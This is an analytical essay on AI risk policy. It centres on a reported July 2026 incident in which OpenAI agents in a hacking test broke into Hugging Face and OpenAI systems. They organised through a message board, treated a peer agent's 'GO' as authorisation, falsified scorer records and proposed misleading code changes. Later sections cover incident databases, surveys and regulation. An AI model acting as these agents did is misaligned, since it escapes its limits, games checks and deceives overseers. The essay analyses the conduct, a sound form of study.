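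The worm led to the founding of the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, which started with four part-time workers. Similar teams in other countries took until about 2005 to build a working network. The essay treats an accident like this as easy to learn from, because the people responsible are in the same country and can explain what happened, whereas a foreign attacker would not. It recommends that the AI industry build the same kind of emergency response now, and much faster. It also warns that reflexively banning certain experiments could slow progress without making anyone safer.

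The causes of the July attack support this reading. The agents that looked for a way to cheat were overwhelmingly ones given tasks they could not do. Many of the tasks were faulty, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into by the intended route. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as one that had been solved.

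OpenAI had also left its best protections out of the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In later experiments, giving the models the instructions and software that customers get reduced their tendency to attack computer systems during the test more than a hundredfold.

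These are OpenAI's own estimates, made with hindsight, and OpenAI benefits from them because it sells the protected version. Even a hundredfold drop might not be enough across tens of thousands of agents, because it took only one agent to start the board and one to find the leaked credentials. Still, the estimates suggest that OpenAI could have made the attack much less likely with tools it already had.

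People also had chances to step in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. The clearest was on 27 June, when responders knew that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network, but let the test continue. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the outage a week later did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

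These lapses make "accident" a fair word but count against "normal" in Perrow's sense, because better management could probably have prevented the attack.

The comparison with the Morris worm is also imperfect. Schneier on Security asks how the two cases differ and why nobody has charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American hacking law under which a jury convicted Morris in 1990. Morris deliberately put his program on other people's computers, while nobody at OpenAI decided to enter Hugging Face's. The worm also did roughly what Morris had written it to do, though far too fast, whereas OpenAI's agents picked the target themselves, found previously unknown weaknesses, and divided up the work.

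### The case for a loss of control

OpenAI told each agent to use only the weakness named in its task and warned that any other method would fail. Many agents wrote that they were breaking the rules and went ahead. One described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on because it might lead to a solution. Another waited to run code on Hugging Face's system until a second agent posted "GO" on the board. It treated that message as authorisation, although no person had given any.

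The agents also organised themselves. Some looked for weaknesses, some searched for credentials, and a few handed out assignments. One coordinator sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. It had other agents recruit volunteers for experiments that would probably make the volunteers fail their own tasks but would help the rest learn about the scorer. This is hard to explain if each agent was only chasing its own score. METR found that agents joined the attack partly because of a general inclination to help their "peers". OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams with an official tool, and it thinks the habit spread from there.

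OpenAI quotes one agent that called the attack "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. Refusal seems to have been rare, since METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack soon after it began.

Some agents went on to falsify the record of what they had done, targeting the automatic scorer. METR found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them small and obvious tests of a method the agents had developed. Summarizing the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In a representative example of the worst cases, an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a misleading description.

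The difference between fooling an automatic scorer and fooling a person matters, because a system would have to deceive people for a long time to take power from them. But this difference may not protect people for long, because a model that has learned to fool a scorer may also try to fool the AI systems that companies use to oversee it.

The events after the server outage are harder to blame on poor system management. OpenAI wiped the first board, and within days agents had built another by a different method. According to OpenAI, the model behind those agents had been in training while the first board existed. During that training, agents sometimes earned rewards for cheating and for tampering with the systems around them, and serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common as training continued. Erasing the board did not remove what the model had learned. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*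 reports that the company itself concluded this was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, was troubled that the agents had operated "undetected for weeks", but staff had detected parts of the activity in May, June and early July. That is little comfort, because it means better alarms alone would not have been enough. Someone would also have needed to understand them and have the authority to stop the test.

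Most of this evidence depends on OpenAI's cooperation. METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove unpublished information from the report. The three investigators spent six days at the company and had far more material than they could read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, read most of it. They found that its analysis contained mistakes and was too favorable to the agents, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The evidence for the main events is stronger, because Hugging Face reconstructed much of the attack separately, before it knew who was behind it.

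### Five questions for each case

The same five questions help separate the cases. The table applies them to the two parts of the July incident, to the PocketOS deletion and to the Morris worm.

| | Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's research cluster, July 2026 | PocketOS, April 2026 | Morris worm, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a person assign the goal? | Yes, a hacking test | Yes, a hacking test | Yes, routine coding | Yes, measuring the network |
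| Did the system go beyond it? | Yes, it attacked outside companies | Yes, it attacked its owner's systems | Yes, it deleted live data | No, but it spread far too fast |
| Did it act against oversight? | Yes, it broke out of isolation and falsified some records | Yes, it took administrator powers | No | Yes, Morris built it to hide |
| Could people stop it? | Yes, once they noticed | Yes, once they noticed | No, it took nine seconds | Yes, but Morris could not |
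| Was the harm reversible? | Mostly, but not the loss of private data | Mostly, after a rebuild | Mostly, after more than 30 hours | Mostly, after a clean-up |

Every system in the table started from a goal a person gave it. None fits the "Terminator" label, which suggests a machine that formed an ambition of its own.

The second and third answers set the July attacks apart. PocketOS's agent went beyond its task but did not work against the people supervising it. The worm hid from administrators because a person had designed it to. OpenAI's agents exceeded their task and worked against the controls on them, and no person had chosen for them to do either.

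Anthropic's models also had an assigned goal and ended up inside real organisations. Whether they acted against oversight depends on whether they could tell that the organisations were real. If a badly configured test leads a model to treat a real company as a practice target, the model is following its instructions and whoever set up the test made the mistake. If the model can tell that the company is real and attacks it anyway, the case is much closer to OpenAI's.

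On the fourth question, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents never copied themselves off OpenAI's computers, so as a last resort somebody could have unplugged the machines. This rules out a lasting escape. By this measure, the worm was further out of control, because thousands of copies were running on machines that Morris couldn't reach.

But being able to shut agents down helps only if someone knows they need to be shut down. OpenAI left the agents running for six days after Hugging Face had shut them out, and during that time they worked their way into OpenAI's own systems. The company then needed more than a week to find the last version of the model, even with all of its staff responding.

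Whether the incidents were ordinary accidents or loss of control therefore depends on the definition. OpenAI lost control by the UN panel's looser definition, because it was not reliably constraining its agents for at least 11 days in July. The incident does not meet the stricter definition, because OpenAI regained control within days of understanding the problem. The attack's limited damage fits a "deviation" on Stix and colleagues' scale, but it was harder to contain than that label implies.

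### What the incidents change

The July attack began in a test, but it had a real victim, and the agents acted without a researcher suggesting the idea. Before 2026, a sceptic could say that AI agents had defied instructions together only in fiction and in laboratory exercises with nothing at stake. Thorstad's first objection to the shutdown experiment, for instance, was that the task was harmless.

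It also provides a real example of the tendency to seek resources whatever the goal, which had mostly been theoretical. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials, access and information for the group because these might be useful later. They did this without being asked, in pursuit of a goal as modest as passing a hacking test.

The same records fit poorly with the claim that systems will try to stay switched on. Some agents knowingly crashed or ended their own runs because the others would learn something from it. A defender of the theory could reply that the group's goal outlasted the individual agents, and that the theory should predict this for thousands of copies of one model. That reply is reasonable, but people did not usually make that prediction.

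Nobody yet knows whether the agents would have caused more serious harm in other circumstances, and METR's investigation did not cover this. Agents that broke into a company to pass a test might have refused to damage a hospital, or they might have justified that to themselves too.

Ordinary lapses, including weak isolation, missing monitors and an alert that nobody acted on, explain why the agents were able to reach Hugging Face. Misalignment explains why they tried, because the model had learned to cheat. Fixing either problem might have prevented the attack, but better isolation would still have left OpenAI with a model that looked for ways out, and a better model might have left the weak isolation unnoticed for years. People who put ordinary failures first can fairly say that basic precautions would have avoided much of the trouble, while their opponents can answer that OpenAI had not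 taken those precautions despite having every reason to.

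## How to weigh frequent harms against rare catastrophes

The attack on Hugging Face was a single event, so nobody can use it to calculate how often something worse will happen. Ordinary failures leave much longer records, but counting won't settle the argument, because the available counts are a poor guide to ordinary failures and almost no guide to catastrophes.

### What the incident databases contain

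The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly from the press, of real-world harms and near misses that AI caused. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group the reports into numbered incidents. By the end of July 2026, the numbering had reached 1,618. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incidents added to the database in the previous three months.

| Type of incident | Number added, May to July 2026 |
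|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 |
| Political influence | 25 |
| Errors in legal, official and news records | 19 |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Fake sexual images | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or delusion | 11 |
| Agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Decisions by public bodies and civil rights | 8 |
| Jobs, pricing and profiling | 5 |

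Each incident counts once, however serious it was. One entry is about a system that skipped graduates' names at a college ceremony in Arizona. Another is about a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part.

Atherton warns against reading these numbers as frequencies. Fourteen of the 25 political incidents concern Kosovo, because he looked closely at local coverage of an election there and then worked back through older stories. A researcher doing the same in Kenya would have produced a different table.

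The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger, automated collection called the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It listed about 19,533 entries at the start of December 2026. An "incident" is an event in which AI led to harm, and a "hazard" is one that could plausibly lead to harm.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how the monitor collects cases from the news. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and neither, and another model looks for duplicates. The OECD does not independently verify the news reports. It gives the number of new entries as about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. The larger figure looks right, since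 the total was 18,935 on 10 November and grew by about 600 in the next three weeks. But the total has also fallen without explanation, from about 17,629 to 17,048 within a few days in September.

The hazards include many events in which nothing went wrong. Those for 1 December include a forecast that AI could destroy the value of property and gold, a credit-rating agency's stress test, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. In September the monitor twice listed Amodei and Altman's call to slow AI development as a hazard. A warning about loss of control can therefore add to the count even though no system has done anything. Another September entry combined the attack on Hugging Face with a copyright lawsuit.

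### Why more reports need not mean more danger

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why the count of AI incidents can rise. People may report a larger share of incidents, they may use AI more, or each use may have become more harmful. Suppose people use a chatbot four times as much as last year, each use is half as likely to cause harm, and journalists now report half of the harms instead of a quarter. The count would quadruple even though the chatbot had become safer to use.

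This makes the published trends hard to interpret. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the total for the first ten months of 2025 had already passed that for all of 2024. But AI use also grew hugely in those years. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that press attention could push the count either way, because interest in AI brings more reports but journalists stop covering failures that have become routine. The paper suggests that under-reporting now matters more.

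Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check a news-based count of incidents against better data. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. Companies reported as many as 22 collisions in a month, while the database never had more than four incidents in a month and had none in 54% of the months. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Allowing for reporting delays did not raise it much.

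From late 2020 to late 2024, the number of incidents stayed about level, but the number per million miles seemed to fall. The fall was small enough to be due to chance. Most kinds of AI have no measure of use equivalent to mileage.

Counting entries can also understate harm, because a single entry can stand for thousands of cases. Mengesha and colleagues found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, because a few described large groups of users, in one case using OpenAI's own statement.

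Other harms never enter the incident databases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a distinct event to report. The slow damage that worries Kasirzadeh and Bales would mostly be missing for the same reason. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that databases give too much weight to large, English-speaking companies, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that people seldom report cases where a safeguard worked.

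The databases are even less informative about loss of control. In an older version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, only 2% of classified incidents happened before a system's release, the stage at which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The tracker also classed 51% of incidents as intentional, so the record covers misuse by people at least as much as AI malfunctions.

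Incident databases are still good evidence that a harm exists, and they set a minimum for how often it happens, but it is a mistake to treat them as measurements of its frequency. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post on the AI Incident Database's site that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline crediting a "study" with finding such fraud on an industrial scale.

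### What four years without a catastrophe can show

AI has not caused a catastrophe in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. If the chance of a catastrophe in any year were *p*, the chance of four years without one would be (1 − *p*)⁴, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 53%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, four years without a catastrophe rule out only a yearly risk above about 53%.

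This figure is an upper limit on the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe, and it would be wrong to quote it as an estimate of that risk. Four years without a catastrophe rule out very little. Such a run had a 96% chance of happening if the yearly risk was 1%, and a 66% chance if it was 10%, so the record favours the lower figure only slightly. It would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to bring the limit down to 1%.

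The calculation also assumes that the years are independent and that the risk stays the same. Both assumptions are doubtful. The chatbots of 2022 could barely act on their own, so the fact that they caused no catastrophe is weak evidence about how safe the agents of 2027 will be. But companies may learn from accidents, which could lower the risk.

The same method works much better for common events. If a complete database recorded 400 failures of some kind in four years, the yearly rate would be between about 90 and 110 at the same level of confidence. People can therefore estimate the frequency of ordinary failures well by counting them properly, but even a perfect count would leave the chance of a catastrophe almost unknown.

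### An invented comparison of costs

If ordinary AI failures happened 100 times a year and cost $10 million each, they would cost $1 billion a year. A catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion and had a 0.01% chance of happening each year would have the same expected yearly cost, because $10 trillion multiplied by 0.01% is $1 billion.

If the yearly risk of the catastrophe is 0.1%, its expected cost is $10 billion a year, ten times that of the ordinary failures, but if the risk is 0.001%, the expected cost falls to $100 million, a tenth of theirs. We could not tell which risk is closer to the truth just because no catastrophe had happened, since it would take about 30,000 years without one to show that the yearly risk was below 0.01%.

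Real figures are also missing for ordinary AI failures. According to its blog, the AI Incident Database has incomplete counts and lacks information about costs.

One risk can be worse than another with the same expected cost. A society can pay $1 billion every year, but losing $10 trillion at once could bring down the banks and governments that would organise the recovery. Extinction would be far worse still, especially to someone who counts the future generations who would never live. The worse they consider extinction to be, the less likely it has to be to outweigh everything else.

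Where to spend money also depends on how much of each harm the money can prevent. Suppose the catastrophe has a yearly probability of 0.1% and an expected cost of $10 billion a year. A programme that reduced that probability by a hundredth would be worth $100 million a year. An equally expensive programme that prevented a fifth of the ordinary failures would be worth $200 million a year, so the money would do more good there even though the catastrophe is the larger danger.

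### What surveys of experts measure

With no record to use, people often turn to expert opinion. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of its kind. According to IT Brew (2024), 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues in the previous year responded. On one question, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was about 5%.

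About 20,000 people received an invitation to the survey, and only around one in seven took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined. He objected that many questions were written from the point of view of people who already feared extinction, and that respondents had to assume for some questions that machines would one day outperform people at every task.

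The answers also depend on how the question is worded. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median probability given for extinction or similar disempowerment from AI was 5%. The median for the same outcome caused specifically by people's failure to control AI was 10%, even though one route to an outcome can't be more likely than the outcome itself. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain the inconsistency, but it is still a reason not to put much weight on the difference between 5% and 10%.

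In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI experts with "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting other kinds of events. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The participants had months to exchange arguments, but the two groups' estimates remained far apart.

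Spread evenly over the years to 2100, those figures come to about 0.04% and 0.005% a year, on either side of the 0.01% at which the two dangers were equal in the invented example. Informed people therefore disagree by enough to change which danger comes first in that example. This does not mean that superforecasters should put ordinary failures first, because extinction would cost much more than $10 trillion.

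Estimates also depend on who is surveyed. At a February 2026 summit on existential security, 59 attendees let the organisers publish their answers, and their median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. People who did not think the danger was serious would have had little reason to attend.

Another survey seems to point the other way. Responsible AI UK, a research programme, asked AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and 3,718 answered. The programme's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% named existential risk, with similar shares in universities and companies. Far more were worried about how people would use AI once it had left the laboratory. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting of answers by hand, writes that existential risk was not among the top ten concerns.

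These results don't contradict AI Impacts' 5% figure, because the outcome that worries researchers most can differ from the one they think most likely. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of mass surveillance at 90%, and name surveillance as their top worry. Another might give extinction only a 1% chance and still name it because they consider it the worst outcome. If every researcher gave extinction a 5% chance, the share who named it as their top worry could still be anything from none to all.

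The 3% figure also leaves out some of the concern about loss of control, because the team separately counted answers from a larger group of researchers who said they were worried about controlling or aligning future AI. The survey is good evidence that extinction is not the main concern of most AI researchers, but headlines that use it to claim these researchers think extinction is impossible are wrong.

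### Whether to use such probabilities at all

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes a remark that people who offer a probability of doom are "just giving you their gut feeling". Narayanan and Kapoor object more carefully that forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a set of similar past events (a reference class) nor a tested model.

AI fits several reference classes, and it is hard to choose between them. Comparing it with electricity and the internet is reassuring, since no such technology has wiped out humanity, but comparing it with encounters between a more capable species and a less capable one is much less so. Both comparisons have some merit, and no data can show which is right.

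A good record on other questions can't show that a forecaster is good at estimating very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.01% chance. Even if the first forecaster is right, there is a 37% chance that none of the disasters will happen, which would make the second look slightly better. Their records might never show who was right, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 100.

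In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor offer predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, but they don't give probabilities. They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right.

The usual reply is that a government that refuses to estimate the chance of a catastrophe must still decide whether to spend money on preventing it. Suppose a government could halve the yearly chance of the hypothetical $10 trillion catastrophe by spending $100 million a year. If it declines because of the cost, it is acting as though the yearly chance were below 0.002%, even if no official has estimated it. The AI Futures Project's argument from Covid-19 has the same basis, since governments that waited for certainty in early 2020 were also taking a risk.

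This reply is partly correct, because a government has to decide what to do, and doing nothing has consequences. But it may have turned the measure down because it doubted that the measure would work or thought it unfair, and neither reason implies anything about the probability. A government that banned a type of AI would also be acting on an assumption, namely that the danger was large enough to justify the ban. Having to decide doesn't show that the assumption is true, so the government would owe the public a reason to believe it.

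### Choosing measures that work under several views

Decision-makers can often avoid needing an exact probability by looking for measures that do reasonably well whichever view is right. In another invented example with the same costs as before, ordinary failures cost $1 billion a year, and the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe is either 0.001% or 0.1% a year.

Three measures are available. A reliability programme costs $100 million and prevents 30% of the ordinary failures. A strict limit on advanced AI costs $500 million and removes 20% of the chance of catastrophe. A shared safeguard costs $100 million, prevents 20% of the ordinary failures and removes 10% of the chance of catastrophe.

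| Measure | Net yearly benefit if the risk is 0.001% | Net yearly benefit if the risk is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability programme | $200 million | $200 million |
| Strict limit | −$480 million | $1,500 million |
| Shared safeguard | $110 million | $1,100 million |

The shared safeguard is not the best choice in either column, but it yields at most $400 million less than the best measure. The strict limit can fall short by $680 million and the reliability programme by $1,300 million. Decision theorists call the rule of minimising this worst shortfall "minimax regret".

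Probabilities still help here, but they can be rough. The shared safeguard has the highest expected benefit for anyone who puts the chance that the higher risk estimate is correct between about 9% and 60%. Two people who put that chance at 15% and 50% disagree a great deal about the danger of AI, but they should choose the same measure.

The result depends on the shared safeguard working well against both ordinary accidents and catastrophe. If it removed only 2% of the chance of catastrophe instead of 10%, it could fall short of the best measure by $1,200 million, and the same rule would favour the strict limit. Many precautions that sound useful against everything may clearly reduce ordinary accidents but have little effect on a system that is trying to get round them. Anyone who recommends a measure as good under every view should have to show its effect under each one.

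Some measures that look safe on one view are harmful on the other. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic action against uncontrollable AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, which is why the strict limit loses money in the table. People who expect a loss of control can answer that the shared safeguard leaves 90% of the catastrophic risk in place, so they would accept it as a first step but not as a reason to give up on stricter limits.

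## How the choice of scenario shapes attention, research and law

Governments have to divide attention as well as money between ordinary failures and loss of control. Critics of doomsday talk often complain that it diverts attention from present harms. Marcus (2026) says in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that a constant focus on end-of-the-world fantasies has made a bad situation worse. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords similarly called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation. One House of Lords committee still declined to rule out a catastrophe.

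This complaint is about cause and effect, so it could be right or wrong however large the danger of extinction is.

### Whether talk of catastrophe is a distraction

The best test so far comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across topics.

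Reading about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their rating of its capability to cause present harms also rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. The rise in the third was smaller and could be due to chance. Participants in the third experiment thought present harms were likelier than existential ones, whatever they had read.

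In the May experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. The larger June experiment found no such effect. If headlines about extinction do distract people from present harms, the effect is small and doesn't appear consistently.

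These ratings are limited because a person can worry more about everything at once. Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than years of news coverage.

Public attention and funding in 2023 provide some longer-term evidence. Interest in extinction from AI rose sharply that spring, but Google searches for AI ethics and algorithmic bias kept growing. Several critics of the AI industry, including Narayanan, gained Twitter followers faster than before. After adjusting for general interest in AI, more searches about existential risk were associated with slightly fewer about copyright and slightly more about the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Most other topics showed no clear relationship. The Ford and MacArthur foundations kept making large grants to groups working on present harms, and in November ten American philanthropies promised more than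 $200 million for such work.

None of this is strong evidence. Interest in AI was growing so fast that a cause could gain attention and still gain less than it would have otherwise. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so grants made in 2023 may reflect earlier priorities.

The experiments and the search and funding data can't show how lawmakers' time is affected. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what institutions put on their agendas, fund and regulate. A committee that spends an afternoon on extinction can't spend that afternoon on wrongly cancelled benefits. To measure the loss, researchers would need to know what the committee would have discussed instead.

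The record is mixed on whether attention to existential risk draws policymakers away from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, although existential risk had been in the news for months. At Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with present harms.

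One proposal can cover both kinds of harm. In June 2026 Amodei asked for mandatory tests of advanced models, together with wage insurance and a larger safety net for people who lose work to AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

In the United States, distraction by extinction risk doesn't explain the federal record very well. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as audits and legal protection for outside safety researchers. If fear of extinction had pushed present harms off the agenda, there should by then have been some federal law to reduce the risk of extinction.

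### Whether AI companies sell fear

Some critics make the related charge that the warnings are advertising. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that when insiders say their products could wipe out humanity, they mean that their own work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) similarly argues that the warnings advertise the technology's extraordinary power.

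Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* makes a version of the charge that does not assume anyone is insincere. It argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate because journalists assume that the people who build AI know best whether it will kill everyone. When the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a BBC presenter that a chance of extinction above 10% was "not unreasonable", she replied "Wow. Oh my god." Critics of the industry, meanwhile, are treated as sceptics or ignored.

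The warnings have not stopped investors. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, about ten weeks after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. It raised $81.3 billion, the largest such sale in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). METR also reviewed the company's internal data and found that it was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. The sale shows that a company can raise money while frightening people, but it doesn't show that the fear helped.

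There is also evidence against the charge that the warnings are marketing. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that the researchers' warnings led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations. It calls the warnings a "massive failure" if they were meant as marketing. It adds that the individuals who speak out can benefit from podcasts, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, although this doesn't make them wrong.

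Some companies have also acted to their own disadvantage. OpenAI said that it paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026 at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). That is the company's own description, and the pause followed an embarrassing breach that would have made it hard to carry on as normal.

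People's motives probably differ, and a profitable warning can still be correct. The charge is a good reason to give little weight to an executive's unsupported estimate of the danger. It is a much weaker reason to doubt evidence that outsiders collected, such as Hugging Face's reconstruction of the July attack.

### Which measures help against which harm

Many proposals appear on both sides' lists. The table gives a judgement on how much each would help.

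| Measure | Against ordinary failures | Against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Helps, if testers check routine work repeatedly | Helps in part, since a model may recognise a test |
| Incident reporting | Helps | Helps, if it covers events inside the developer |
| Security of critical systems | Helps | Helps, but less if the AI already has authorised access |
| Liability | Helps, if victims can show who was at fault | Helps little, since no company could pay for a catastrophe |
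| Independent audits | Help, if auditors check reliability | Help, if auditors can see unreleased models |
| Open model release | Mixed, since outsiders can fix faults but nobody can recall a model | Mostly harmful, though outsiders can study the model |
| Licensing | Helps a little, and may reduce competition | Helps, if the licensing body is competent |
| Pauses | Help little | Help, if developers use the time well |

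The scope of testing and audits depends on which scenario lawmakers have in mind. The tests Amodei asked for in June concern cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. A model could pass all of them and still delete a customer's database. Rabanser and colleagues' reliability tests might well predict the deletion, but they wouldn't expose a model that behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. A government that wanted protection against both problems would need both kinds of test.

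The two harms differ most clearly in how well liability deters them. If an AI agent destroys a small firm's records, the firm can sue, and the prospect of many such lawsuits gives the developer a reason to be careful. But a developer that caused a trillion dollars of damage would go bankrupt after paying a small part of it, so the threat of a lawsuit can't make it careful enough. Amodei wants to keep existing liability rules and add regulation, and he says that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on this, though he thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still badly inadequate.

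The choice of scenario also affects who should make the law. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz agrees for advanced models, but would let federal law override state law on some everyday matters such as deepfakes, content labels and child safety. Someone more worried about ordinary failures might prefer the reverse, because state experiments are safest and most informative for these harms.

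### Where the priorities conflict

Open release and licensing cause the sharpest disagreement. Suppose each company with a very powerful model has a 1% chance of losing control of it each year. With 20 such companies working independently, the chance that at least one loses control in a given year is about 18%. With three companies, it is about 3%. Even if each of the three were six times as likely to lose control, the total risk would still be slightly lower than with 20.

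Anyone who thinks a single loss of control could be irreversible will want fewer companies to have models that could cause one. But if only three companies had them, those companies would hold enormous power, and so would the officials who chose them. Hospitals and banks would depend on the same few suppliers, so one faulty update could stop many of them at once, as CrowdStrike's did. Wide release gives accidents more places to start, but it also lets outsiders find faults, build defences and switch suppliers.

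Kapoor and Narayanan prefer building resilience to nonproliferation. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but limiting their spread still took decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation. AI has no equivalent chokepoint. Kapoor and Narayanan think open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones.

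To stop powerful AI from spreading, a government would have to keep adding restrictions. It might first license new models, then ban open-weight ones, and eventually control where researchers can travel. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, these restrictions could suddenly fail in a society that had neglected its other defences.

Kapoor and Narayanan do not reject all restrictions. They call a measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses the normal process of making law. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. They consider US limits on chip exports a modest step, and they accept that voluntary tests before release could give defenders time to prepare.

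Kapoor and Narayanan's main example of resilience is computer security. For years, automated tools that anyone can download for free have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. These tools have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption in case criminals used it, and investigated a programmer for publishing encryption software. Online banking now depends on encryption. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions were painful, and that at one time 15-year-olds could take down the websites of leading online shops.

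The writer Derek Thompson, to whom the essay replies, thinks AI is too unusual for these precedents to be reassuring. Its dangers can surprise even its developers, and he thinks this justifies the government in stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that he doesn't say exactly which restrictions he wants.

Even without those details, the opposing case has some merit. Defenders can do a lot with a few months' warning if they know which flaws to fix. Resilience also requires society to survive the first disaster and learn from it, which it could not do after an irreversible catastrophe. And it depends on many public bodies doing their jobs well, which the essay admits the US government is not known for.

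Resilience can still reduce some extreme dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of orders for synthetic biological material, because an attacker would need to obtain the ingredients with or without help from AI. In late November 2026, Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* that the United States now has a national policy on screening orders for nucleic acids, the molecules that carry genetic instructions.

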